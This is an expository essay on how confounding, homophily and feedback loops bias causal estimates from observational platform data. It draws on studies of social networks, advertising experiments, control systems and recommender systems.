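Friends on a social network tend to behave alike, for example by buying the same phones and sharing the same articles, and marketers and social scientists want to know whether one friend's behaviour causes the other's. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from a question that parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might follow Joey off the bridge because Joey inspired him. He might also jump because he has a taste for thrills,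 which led to the love of roller-coasters that made him and Joey friends. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did in November 1940. The tendency of similar people to become friends is called homophily, and it is latent when nobody has recorded the trait that makes them similar.

The distinction matters when planning an intervention, because restraining Joey will tend to keep Ian on the bridge too if Ian copies him, but not if they are merely alike.

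Homophily can look like influence, as a small example shows. Suppose half of a network's users are thrill-seekers, who each post a stunt video with probability one half. Other users never post one, and nobody copies anybody. Among 10,000 random pairs of users, about 5,000 are alike and 5,000 are mixed. If 10 per cent of the similar pairs and 2 per cent of the mixed pairs become friends, there will be about 600 pairs of friends, and the two people will be alike in about 500 of them. Suppose Ian and Joey are one of these pairs of friends. If Joey has posted a stunt video, he must be a thrill-seeker, so Ian is one with probability 5/6 and posts a video with probability 42 per cent. If Joey has not posted one, the probability that Ian posts is 19 per cent. If Ian and Joey were a random pair instead, it would be 25 per cent whether or not Joey had posted.

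In this example the friendship is a collider. Both people's traits are causes of it, so by studying only friends the analyst creates a connection between traits that were independent in the population. In a causal graph the connection runs

Joey's behaviour ← Joey's trait → friendship ← Ian's trait → Ian's behaviour.

Studying influence between friends more or less requires selecting on friendship, so the analyst cannot drop that variable. Shalizi and Thomas show that the confounding path stays open even if the analyst adjusts for each person's earlier behaviour or other recorded traits, adds a third friend, lets friendships change over time, or assumes that all relationships between variables are linear.

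Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, whose 2007 study reported that obesity seemed to spread between friends, tried to separate influence from similarity by looking at one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity alone should produce an equal association in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on a simulated network of 400 people who had a hidden trait and no influence on each other. People preferred friends with similar values of the trait, and also preferred to name friends near the middle of its range. In about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, the regression gave an asymmetry in the direction that would normally suggest influence. This happened because the people named as friends differed systematically in the trait from those who named them, and the relation between the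 trait and behaviour varied across the trait's range.

Social influence can also be mistaken for an effect of social type. In another of their simulations, people start with random preferences and then copy randomly chosen neighbours, in a network where neighbours tend to belong to the same social type. Social type comes to predict preference, although it has no effect on preference. In one run the association was significantly positive for a time, then significantly negative. Much survey research on class and taste relies on associations of this sort.

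Shalizi and Thomas show that the recorded data are compatible with both explanations unless the analyst adds strong assumptions or measures the right traits. They do not claim that influence is rare or that it can never be measured. Measuring everything that drives both friendship and behaviour would be enough, but judging whether a study has done so requires knowledge of the subject rather than statistics.

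### Adjustment against experiments

In practice, the hidden confounders might be weak, or a log with thousands of variables might record nearly all the confounders. To find out how much bias remains, researchers can estimate an effect by adjustment and compare it with the result of a randomised experiment on the same population. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 for a job-training programme, and online platforms have since made much larger comparisons possible.

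Companies have a practical interest in whether adjustment works. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025), which describes Amazon's system for crediting sales to ads, notes that experiments give unbiased answers that may be too noisy to use. Models trained on passive data are precise and easy to run at scale, but might be biased.

#### Facebook advertisements

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020, covering about 7.9 billion combinations of a user and an experiment. In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. The ad still competed in the auction for each ad slot shown to control users, but if it won, Facebook showed them the runner-up ad instead, so they saw what they would have seen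 without the campaign. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses this kind of control group, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025).

To imitate an advertiser who had not run an experiment, Gordon and colleagues then ignored the control group. They compared people in the test group who saw the ad (77 per cent in the median experiment) with those who did not, adjusting for over 5,000 features. These included age, number of friends, interests, recent activity on Facebook, earlier purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond.

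They tried stratified matching and double machine learning. Stratified matching predicts each user's chance of seeing the ad and compares users whose chances are about equal. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys. It then applies both models to users left out of their training and uses both sets of predictions to correct the comparison.

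The results are given as lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it. A lift of 5 per cent means 105 purchases where there would otherwise have been 100.

| Type of outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Stratified matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
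| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser relying on double machine learning, the better method, would have believed that ads were three to five times as effective as they were. Its estimate differed significantly from the experimental one for about three quarters of the 1,673 outcomes. Adjustment was more accurate than the raw comparison roughly four times out of five, and it removed at least half of the bias in more than half of cases, but the remaining bias was still larger than most of the effects.

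Gordon and colleagues believe that this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook's delivery system keeps updating its predictions of who will respond, but the researchers' record of most user characteristics dated from the Sunday before the campaign began. An ad reaches a user only if it enters an auction, wins it and then appears on the screen. The platform does not normally store the details of each auction, and there are probably billions a day.

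Some of the missing detail would not matter. Which rival advertisers were bidding at nine in the evening is close to random with respect to one person's shoe-buying, and that kind of randomness helps. The harmful details are those that predict both purchases and exposure, such as a fresh sign of interest on Tuesday or an unusual amount of time online that week. The methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, which fits this explanation.

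#### Twitter settings

*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) examines cases in which users themselves decide whether to use a feature. Twitter had run experiments on four features: personalised push notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline, and a filter that hides low-quality notifications. The control group never got the feature, while the treatment group had it by default but could switch it off, and between 1 and 10 per cent of them did.

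The passive comparison was between people in the treatment group who kept the feature and those in the same group who switched it off. The researchers adjusted for 12 variables that they thought might matter, including account age, numbers of tweets and followers, and several privacy settings. They tried a raw comparison and three kinds of adjustment, and judged the results against those of the experiments, corrected for the people who opted out.

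In all the passive estimates, notifications, emails and the algorithmic timeline appeared to reduce the time people spent on Twitter, but the experiments showed that they increased it. For the fourth feature, the filter, which reduces how often people block strangers who mention them, the estimates had the right sign but were 2.5 to 5 times too large.

A hidden confounder can flip the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose a feature raises average use from 30 minutes to 32, but most people who change their settings are enthusiasts who spend 40 minutes on the app regardless. Comparing those who kept the feature with those who dropped it gives 32 against 40, so the feature seems to reduce use by 8 minutes. Milli and colleagues consider this kind of enthusiasm a possible explanation, even though they tried to adjust for it. Another is that people drop a feature because it makes the app worse for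 them, and then use the app more without it. In that case, the hidden confounder is what each person wants from Twitter. Milli and colleagues call this a "Catch-22": platforms give people control because nobody has an adequate model of their preferences, but adjustment requires roughly that model.

#### Shared links

The third test had a much better result. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied the problem that Shalizi and Thomas had raised. They asked how much more likely people are to share a link on Facebook when they see that a friend has shared it.

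In the experiment, Facebook randomly selected a small percentage of pairs of a user and a web link, and hid from the user any story about a friend sharing that link. Users shared the link 0.130 per cent of the time when they saw such a story and 0.019 per cent of the time when it was hidden, a ratio of 6.8. For the passive comparison, the researchers replaced the experimental control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which a user had not seen a friend share the link. They then adjusted for different sets of variables, separately for each website.

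| Adjusted for | Variables | How many times as likely to share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the website | 0 | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | 2 | 22.5 |
| These and general activity on Facebook | 15 | 20.0 |
| These and past sharing from the same website | 16 | 8.8 |
| These and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 3,719 | 7.4 |
| Experiment | | 6.8 |

The raw estimate was too high by 320 per cent. Adjusting for age and gender, the variables researchers most often have, made little difference. One variable, the number of links from the same website that the person had shared in the previous six months, removed most of the bias, and the full set of variables removed 97 per cent of it. The final estimate of 7.4 was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

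### Why did it work for shared links?

Gordon and colleagues had more variables, so the number of variables is not the explanation. In terms of the omitted-variable formula, a long list of features helps only if it reduces the remaining imbalance in whatever drives both exposure and outcome. For shared links, the main hidden trait is probably interest in a particular website. People who like a newspaper have friends who like it, so they see more of its articles in their feeds, and they would have shared more of them anyway. A count of past shares from that newspaper measures this interest almost directly. Shalizi and Thomas had said that measuring the traits behind behaviour would solve the problem, and past behaviour of the same kind turned out to be a good substitute for those traits.

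The best evidence for this explanation comes from within the study. Eckles and Bakshy divided the websites into five groups according to how many people had shared their links before the experiment. For the least popular fifth, every passive estimate was substantially biased, however many variables it adjusted for. Hardly anybody had shared links from those sites before, so there was almost no past sharing to adjust for. The users, methods and platform were the same across the five groups, so this comparison is more convincing than any contrast between the three studies. The result is also a problem for research on how new products and ideas spread, because they have little sharing history either.

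The Twitter researchers had nothing comparable to a record of past sharing. An account's age and number of followers are weak predictors of whether someone finds notifications annoying. Gordon and colleagues had up to a month of past purchases, but most users have probably never bought anything from most advertisers, so there was little relevant history to adjust for, much as with the unpopular websites. The ad system they studied was also designed to find people who were about to buy. Six months of history can capture the long-standing interests that partly determine who sees a friend's shared link, whereas an ad reaches people partly because of a prediction that may be only seconds old.

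The contrast looks greater than it was because the effects differed in size. Each estimate depends on working out what the exposed people would have done without exposure. In the study of links, the full adjustment put this rate at 0.0175 per cent, about 9 per cent below the experimental value of 0.0192 per cent. When the true effect is a 6.8-fold increase, an error of 9 per cent barely matters. With an ad whose true lift was 5 per cent, the same error would produce an estimated lift of 15 per cent, three times the true value. Taking the medians at face value, double machine learning's estimate of 24 per cent for purchases corresponds to an error of about 15 per cent in the same quantity, which is worse but not drastically so. Adjustment that is accurate enough for large effects can therefore be useless for small ones, which include most advertising effects.

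### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, report a more recent test from outside social media, using a new feature of Microsoft Windows. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random subset of one group of computers. In another, very similar group, some users had already chosen to switch it on. The researchers had data on the same user characteristics and the same two outcomes for both groups.

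For the first outcome, a general measure of the computer's performance, careful adjustment recovered the experimental effect. For the second, which the feature was specifically meant to change, the same methods all failed on the same data and users. Their estimates were barely better than a raw comparison, with a fall of 54 per cent when the true fall was 43 per cent. This was probably because Microsoft's standard list of characteristics included the main influences on general performance but missed something specific to the second outcome.

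Young and Dillon also found that, even for the outcome where adjustment worked, badly tuned machine-learning models gave estimates no better than the raw comparison. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026) reports a more extreme example from a simulation of marketing mix models, which estimate the return on advertising from changes in spending and sales over time. The true return was 4.20 dollars of sales per dollar of advertising, but a standard model estimated 10.66. Giving the model the actual confounders, which no real analyst would have, lowered the estimate only to 8.45. Adjustment therefore requires both the right variables and a model that uses them correctly.

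Medical researchers run similar comparisons. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) reviews methods for finding groups of patients in whom the passive data and the trial give different results. It also cites work by Fawkes and colleagues on the fundamental limits of using a trial to validate or refute a passive study.

### Could anyone have known without the experiment?

The usual checks would not have distinguished the successful adjustments from the failed ones. In the Twitter study, weighting left nearly all of the 12 variables well balanced between people who kept a feature and people who dropped it, so by the customary standard the adjustment had worked. For three of the four features, different methods also agreed on the sign, and they were all wrong. In the Windows study, a sensitivity analysis rated the accurate estimate as fragile and the biased one as robust,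 because it tested whether a hidden confounder could bring the estimate down to zero. The first effect was real but so tiny that almost any confounder could have done so, while the second was so large that most of it remained even after allowing for a serious bias.

In the Windows study, the recorded characteristics barely predicted the second outcome among people who used the feature, which suggested that something important was missing. Better prediction would not have been a reason to trust the estimates, though. Gordon and colleagues' models predicted both exposure and purchases moderately well, and their estimates were still far off.

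The study of shared links looks like an obvious success only because the true value, 6.8, was available for comparison. Without it, an analyst would have seen the estimate fall from 28.5 to 20.0, then to 8.8, then to 7.4, and could not have told whether another thousand variables would leave it there or lower it to 2. An analyst with only the 15 ordinary variables would have reported 20.0, with a confidence interval of about 18 to 22, far above the true value. Confidence intervals reflect sampling error, but they are calculated on the assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

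Researchers outside the platform are in a particularly weak position because they cannot run the experiment that would check their work. All three social-media studies had at least one author who worked for the platform. According to the journal version of *Close Enough?*, Gordon and Zettelmeyer, both university professors, became Facebook employees for three hours a week to get access to the data.

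## Feedback: when an outcome acts back on its cause

Feedback occurs when an outcome influences later values of its own cause. For example, a doctor raises a dose because the last one did not bring a fever down, or a video app recommends more cooking videos to someone who watched one yesterday. Unlike confounding, feedback does not require a third variable.

Spread out over time, a loop becomes a chain of ordinary arrows:

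video on Monday → visit on Tuesday → video on Tuesday → visit on Wednesday.

No event in the chain affects an earlier one, but Tuesday's visit still complicates the analysis. Suppose that visiting on Tuesday also makes a Wednesday visit more likely through habit. An analyst who wants the effect of Tuesday's video should then adjust for Tuesday's visit, because it is a confounder. An analyst who wants the effect of Monday's video should not, because the visit is a mediator of that effect. For the combined effect of both videos, ordinary adjustment gives a wrong estimate whether or not it includes Tuesday's visit.

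Feedback distorts records in two main ways. A controller, such as a thermostat, holds an outcome steady, which hides real effects. A system that learns from the results of its own choices, such as a recommender, can wrongly treat those choices as evidence of its users' tastes.

### A driver on a hilly road

The economist Nick Rowe gave a well-known example of control in a 2012 blog post, "Why are (almost all) economists unaware of Milton Friedman's thermostat?", which the political scientist Henry Farrell quoted at length in Washington Monthly. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down but the speed stays the same, so the passenger wrongly concludes that neither pedals nor hills affect speed.

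Let T be how far the driver presses the throttle beyond its usual position, H the slope of the road, and S the resulting change in speed, measured from the speed the driver wants. With suitable units,

S = T − H,

so the true effect of the throttle is +1. If the driver sets T = H, S is always zero. In a real car the speed would still wobble with gusts of wind that the driver could not foresee, but the wobbles would have nothing to do with T or H, and throttle and speed would be uncorrelated.

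A driver who compensates for only four fifths of each hill, so that T = 0.8H, produces a stranger record.

| Slope (H) | Throttle (T) | Change in speed (S) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (downhill) | −8 | +2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 (uphill) | +8 | −2 |

The car is slowest when the pedal is furthest down. Since H = 1.25T, S = T − H becomes S = −0.25T, and a regression of speed on throttle gives −0.25 when the true effect is +1. Data from a longer drive would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

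Adjusting for the slope does not solve the problem, because T is always the same multiple of H. The driver never presses the pedal differently on two equal hills, so the record has no overlap, in the sense used for advertisements. The true equation fits the record perfectly, but so do S = −0.2H, in which the pedal has no effect, and S = 3T − 2.6H, in which it has three times its true effect.

The slope of −0.25 accurately describes the driver's behavior but contains no information about the engine. Suppose the driver ignores the road and watches only the speedometer, pressing the pedal by four units for every unit of lost speed, so that T = −4S. Substituting this into S = T − H gives S = −0.2H and T = 0.8H, which is exactly the record in the table. The regression line S = −0.25T is the driver's rule, T = −4S, solved for S.

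Rowe took the name from an article about the US central bank. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the same room with a reasonably good one. From 1988 to 1997, while money was changing hands faster and faster, the Federal Reserve held the growth of the money supply to 3.2 per cent a year. When the speed of circulation fell again, the Fed let money grow by 7.5 per cent a year. Inflation stayed low throughout. An observer like Rowe's passenger would see money growth more than double without any effect on prices. Friedman drew the opposite conclusion because he began with a theory of how money affects prices. (He did not discuss missing correlations in the article. That lesson is Rowe's.)

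Farrell applied the example to elections. Campaigns can appear not to matter because their staff respond to changing conditions, as the driver responds to hills, and the efforts often cancel out. An observer might also blame a defeat on a decision that was the best one available in a bad situation.

### Clumsy drivers and random pushes

Rowe also argued that watching an unskilled driver would not help, because the analyst would then be measuring the driver's mistakes. This is right for the driver who sets T = 0.8H, whose mistakes depend entirely on the slope, but too strong for a driver whose foot also twitches at random. The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked through a similar case in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021). He sets his heating and cooling each morning according to the outdoor temperature, but a little sloppily. As long as the sloppiness is independent of everything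 else, regressing indoor temperature on both the outdoor temperature and the heating setting estimates both effects correctly.

In the car, let d be a small random push on the pedal, either a twitch or something an experimenter adds. Then T = 0.8H + d, and S = −0.2H + d. To recover the pedal's effect on speed, the analyst must know either the pushes or the slopes. Regressing S on d gives +1, even if nobody has recorded the slope, because speed rises one for one with the push. Regressing S on T and H together also works, because T is no longer an exact multiple of H. Regressing S on T alone still fails. If slopes have a standard deviation of 10 and pushes a standard deviation of 1, it gives −0.23, hardly better than before.

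A driver who watches the speedometer will counteract the push. With T = −4S + d, a push of one unit moves the throttle and the speed by only 0.2 each. Their ratio is still +1, so the method still works, but the movement is a fifth as large and harder to detect.

Natural twitches are also less reliable than deliberate pushes, since they have to be unrelated to anything else that affects speed. Suppose the driver feels a headwind that nobody records and compensates for it as they do for a slope. The wind is then a hidden confounder, and if it moves the throttle as much as the twitches do, regressing speed on throttle and slope gives about 0.5, half the true effect.

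Rowe also suggested looking at a hill so steep that the driver has the pedal on the floor. The throttle cannot open any further to offset the slope, so the car slows down and the effect of the slope appears in the record.

### What control does to faithfulness

Pearl's method of finding causes in passive data assumes faithfulness, so it treats a missing correlation as evidence about which arrows to leave out of the causal graph. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2013) argues that control systems routinely violate faithfulness, because their function is to remove the correlations that such methods use.

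Kennaway's simplest simulation works like a car's cruise control. Speed is the sum of the throttle and a disturbance, which covers hills, wind and everything else. The controller measures only the speed. It keeps opening the throttle while the car is too slow and keeps closing it while the car is too fast, at a rate proportional to the error:

rate of change of T = k × (target speed − actual speed).

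The disturbance varied randomly over about a second, while the controller responded in about a hundredth of a second. In a 1,000-second simulation, the correlations were as follows.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle and speed | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and speed | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and throttle | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these runs. By that standard, the variables with direct causal links are uncorrelated, while the hills and the throttle, which have no direct link, are almost perfectly correlated. The hills influence the throttle only through the speed, which is correlated with neither. An algorithm that removed the arrow between every uncorrelated pair would leave speed unconnected and join the hills directly to the throttle.

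The correlation between throttle and speed is near zero because the error in the speed determines how fast the throttle moves, and over a long drive the throttle passes each position about as often on the way up as on the way down. Each throttle position therefore occurs about equally often with speeds slightly too low and slightly too high. Kennaway proves that, over a long record, any quantity that stays within bounds has a near-zero correlation with its own rate of change. The pattern doesn't depend on finely balanced numbers, and it persists with a longer record or a somewhat different k.

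Measuring most of the disturbance may still help little. In another run, Kennaway let the analyst record 90 per cent of the variation in the disturbance. Throttle plus disturbance would equal speed exactly if the measurement were complete, but throttle plus the recorded part had a correlation of only 0.13 with speed. The controller kept speed so steady that the unrecorded part of the disturbance varied much more than speed did.

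Controllers can also confuse experimenters. Someone who puts a candle next to a room thermostat will find that the rest of the room gets colder, and may look for a sensor that detects candles. Kennaway recommends using this behaviour as a test, an idea he credits to William Powers. The experimenter disturbs a variable in a way that should change it. If it doesn't change, that is evidence that something is controlling it, and the experimenter looks for whatever moved to oppose the disturbance.

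### Are such failures rare?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has measure zero. If nature picked the driver's compensation at random from all the numbers between 0 and 2, the chance of getting exactly 1 would be zero, but the driver is aiming for 1. The 2026 article *When Dependence Disappears* quotes the philosopher Holly Andersen, who made this objection in 2013. She argued that the defence works only if all parameter values are about equally probable, whereas in living systems that maintain an equilibrium, the values are "disproportionately likely to be centered around the balanced values". She added that near-cancellation causes the same problem, because researchers with limited data cannot tell a tiny correlation from none.

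Policy can have the same effect as biology. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, recounts an example from Daniel Steel in which city planners improve the roads, worry that people will drive faster, and hire just enough extra police to keep road deaths level. If the plan succeeds, better roads have no net effect on deaths, although they would have changed them without the extra police.

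Weinberger goes further than Andersen and argues that most such failures do not involve cancellation. His main example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with a pair of spinning balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again. A brief change in the engine's workload alters its speed at once, which alters the valve, which alters the speed a moment later. An unbroken chain of causes connects the change in workload to the engine's speed a hundred steps later, yet by then the two are uncorrelated. This does not depend on two opposing paths happening to match in strength, so an argument that such matches are improbable does not apply. The effect of a push on an ordinary pendulum with some friction fades in the same way, so Weinberger expects these failures to be widespread.

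He also thinks they are mostly harmless. One causal model can describe the governor from moment to moment and another can describe it once it has settled, each accurate at its own time scale. For example, turning on an oven does not affect the long-run temperature of a room with a working thermostat. He suggests that causal inference would be much harder if every small disturbance had a lasting effect.

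This seems right for questions that leave the controller in place. A passenger who says that hills make no difference to the car's speed will predict future journeys well as long as the same driver is at the wheel. The disagreement with Kennaway matters when somebody plans to change or remove the controller, such as by taking the thermostat off the wall. The model of the settled room is then no help, and an analyst cannot tell from the record of steady temperatures which other model to use. An analyst who does not know there is a controller may not realise there is a choice of models.

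### Would a finer record help?

If a controller needs time to respond, measuring more often might catch the effects before the controller removes them. Frequent enough measurements do contain more information. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate at which the voltage changes. Readings taken very close together trace smooth curves that reveal the connection between voltage and current, but at long intervals they form a shapeless cloud in which no statistical measure will find it.

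But more frequent readings do not restore the correlations. Kennaway repeated the simulations with disturbances ten times as fast as the controller's response, so the controller could not keep up. Many of the earlier patterns disappeared, yet throttle and speed were still uncorrelated, for the same mathematical reason. An analyst who compared the speed with the throttle's rate of change would find an exact relation, but it is the controller's rule, like the −0.25 in the table of hills. How the car responds to the throttle would still depend on disturbances that the record may not include.

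### Effects that change sign

*When Dependence Disappears* describes another way feedback can hide causes, without anything holding the outcome steady. In many ecological systems, the effect of one variable on another depends on the state of the whole system. The article gives a hypothetical example of predators and prey that move between two phases. More predators increase prey growth in one phase and reduce it in the other. If the system spends half its time in each phase, an analyst who pools all the data will find almost no relation between the two, even though predators affect prey at every moment.

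The article acknowledges that exact independence is rare in such systems but argues that "effective independence" is just as much of a problem. For example, an analyst needs nearly 40,000 independent observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero, and few ecologists have that many. Including time lags helps only partly, because the phase is usually not recorded. The article finds more promise in methods that reconstruct a system's hidden state from the recent history of one variable and then check whether that history also reveals the state of another.

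This argument is weaker than the one about control. A thermostat constantly pushes the temperature back towards its setting, but nothing in the predator example pushes the system towards spending equal time in the two phases. If the predators' effects in the two phases are equally strong but opposite, and the system spends 60 per cent of its time in one phase, a fifth of the effect remains in the pooled data, which is often enough to detect.

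### A recommender that learns from its own choices

A recommender can create patterns in its data as well as hide them. It ranks items by its current estimate of what each user likes and shows the top ones. Users can click only on the items they are shown. The company retrains the system on those clicks, and the new estimates determine the next ranking.

Suppose two new videos are equally good, and one viewer in ten would click on either. The app shows each video to 100 people, and by luck the first gets 13 clicks and the second gets 7. The app therefore shows the first to 950 more people and the second to 50 more. One in ten of these viewers clicks, adding 95 clicks to the first video and 5 to the second, for totals of 108 and 12. A system that ranks videos by total clicks will treat the first as nine times as popular as the second.

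A system that divides clicks by views will do better, since the rates are 10.3 and 8.0 per cent, but its estimate for the second video improves slowly because few people see it. If the app had dropped that video after the first round, the estimate would have stayed at 7 per cent.

The same thing can happen to the system's model of its users. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe one person who likes drama and horror films and another who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to show both a drama. Both rate it highly, so the system shows them more dramas, which they also rate highly. It will then model the two as having identical tastes, and every rating in its records will be consistent with that.

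These are examples of what Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call performative prediction, in which acting on a model's predictions changes the outcomes it predicts. The farmer who stopped irrigating because the forecast was for moist soil had the same problem. Driving models can have a related problem when they learn to copy their own past actions.

### Does the loop make people more alike?

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user had fixed tastes and chose one item per step, favouring items that suited those tastes and items near the top of the recommender's list. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random recommender and an ideal one that had exact data on how much each user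 would enjoy each item.

To measure how alike people's behaviour became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated what share of the items chosen by either user had been chosen by both. When they trained the recommenders only once, this share rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. When they retrained the recommenders at every step on all the data so far, every system except the random one pushed the share above that level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in users' enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of the user they were paired with.

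Tastes in the simulation never changed, so all of the extra similarity came from what the systems showed people. An analyst who had only the log of choices would see users' behaviour converging and could easily conclude that their tastes were converging too.

Krauth and colleagues later found that the loop may not be the main cause. They compared an ordinary recommender, which learned from responses to its own recommendations, with an otherwise identical one that learned from responses to randomly chosen items. In a simulation based on film ratings, the ordinary recommender made users more alike. In a simulation built to reproduce the one by Chaney and colleagues, it made them less alike than the recommender that learned from random items.

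The two studies used different baselines. Chaney and colleagues compared each system with an ideal one, so the excess similarity they measured includes any caused by the algorithm's own simplifications, such as describing every user with a few numbers. Krauth and colleagues held the algorithm fixed and varied only the source of its data, which is a better test of the feedback loop. Both studies used simulated users. On this evidence, feedback biases what a recommender learns about its users, but whether it also makes them behave more alike depends on the system.

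The loop also affects how researchers judge new recommenders. They often test a new system on clicks that an older one collected, so it can score well by resembling the old one. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, checked such tests against two datasets, Yahoo! and Coat, in which users had rated randomly chosen items. They found that a very small minority of items, which the old system had shown very often, could reverse the conclusion that the great majority of the data supported. They then grouped items by how likely the old system had been to show them and compared the recommenders within each group. This improved agreement with the rankings from the randomised ratings by 14 per cent on Yahoo! and 40 per cent on Coat.

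### Breaking the loop by adjustment

A company that runs a recommender has one large advantage over most analysts, which is that it knows how the system chose each recommendation. Krauth and colleagues use this to correct for the loop. In their causal graph, past ratings influence the next recommendation only through the system's current estimate of users' preferences. Users' true preferences influence their ratings, but they too can reach the recommendations only through that estimate. It is therefore enough to adjust for the estimate. If A is the set of recommendations, R the ratings and E the estimate at the time, then

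P(R|do(A=a)) = Σ_e P(R|A=a, E=e) · P(E=e),

which is the adjustment formula from the shoe advertisement with E in place of usage. In practice, the method gives extra weight to ratings of items that the system was unlikely to recommend.

The formula requires overlap, meaning that the system could have recommended any set of items to any set of users. Real recommenders routinely violate this, for instance by never recommending the same film twice to the same person. Krauth and colleagues therefore offer a second version that fills the gaps with data from other times. It requires that each user had some chance of seeing each item at some point, that the effect of a recommendation on a rating stays the same over time, and that recommending an item to one user does not affect anyone else's ratings at that step. The second condition would fail if people tire of dramas, and the third would fail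 if they share what they watch with friends. The causal graph is also an assumption, and it is wrong if something outside the system's estimate, such as a holiday promotion, influences both what the app shows and how people rate it.

On a simulated benchmark where all the conditions held, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method. Learning from randomly chosen items still worked better in most of the other tests.

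### Confounding from ordinary engineering

Knowing why the system made each recommendation helps only if the company uses that knowledge. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), by Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo, describes how engineers can create a hidden confounder from data they already have.

Suppose an app has two ads and two equally large groups of users, regulars and newcomers, with the following click rates.

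| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 10% | 12% |
| Newcomers | 6% | 2% |
| Average | 8% | 7% |

A system that uses each user's group to choose ads will show ad B to regulars and ad A to newcomers, for an overall click rate of 9 per cent. Suppose the engineers decide that the group variable is not worth the trouble and remove it. The best policy without it is to show everyone ad A, for a click rate of 8 per cent. But they train the simpler model on yesterday's log, in which ad B went to regulars and got 12 per cent while ad A went to newcomers and got 6 per cent. Ad B therefore appears twice as good, so the model shows it to everyone, and the click rate falls to 7 per cent.

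In simulations by Merkov and colleagues, a mistake of this kind reduced clicks for one day and then disappeared. The simpler model's own log no longer depended on the missing variable, and a small share of random recommendations provided the data to correct the error. The mistake lasts longer when a company runs an A/B test, trying two versions of its system on different users, and trains both versions on their combined log. For as long as the test runs, the version without the variable keeps learning from recommendations that the other version made using the variable. The test results then make the version with the variable look better than it should. Training each version on its own log fixes the problem but leaves each with less data.

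A similar problem arises when one team models who clicks on an ad and another team, using different variables, models who buys after clicking. The system combines the two models to choose ads, so its choices depend on every variable used in either model. Each team's model therefore leaves out some of the variables that determined its own training data.

Merkov and colleagues say that a recommender's owner has, in principle, all the information behind every recommendation, so hidden confounding need never occur. But in the Facebook advertising study, the platform did not normally keep the details of each ad auction. A system may use information to decide what to show without saving it for later analysis.

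### Votes that attract votes

The best direct evidence that early responses shape later ones among real people comes from a randomised experiment on a social news website, reported in *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013). The site's users vote comments up or down and can see each comment's current score. Comments with good early scores usually finish with good scores, but this might only mean that good comments please both early and late readers. To separate social influence from quality, the researchers gave randomly chosen comments an artificial first vote as soon as they appeared, so that the vote was unrelated to the comment's quality. Over five months, about 4,000 of the site's 101,281 new comments received a fake up-vote and about 1,900 a fake down-vote, while the rest were the control group.

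A single fake up-vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised the average final score by 25 per cent. Fake down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but they also prompted other readers to vote the comment up, and the final scores were about the same as in the control group. The herding was clear for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics or general news.

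A site that ranked its comments by score would therefore overrate those that were lucky with their first reader. Marking down every high score by a fixed amount would not correct this, because many comments earn their scores and the vote log does not show which ones did. The website's ordinary records also contained early upvotes and downvotes, but these came from people who had read the comments, so bad early votes and bad comments nearly always coincided.

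## Missing counterfactuals: the outcomes no record contains

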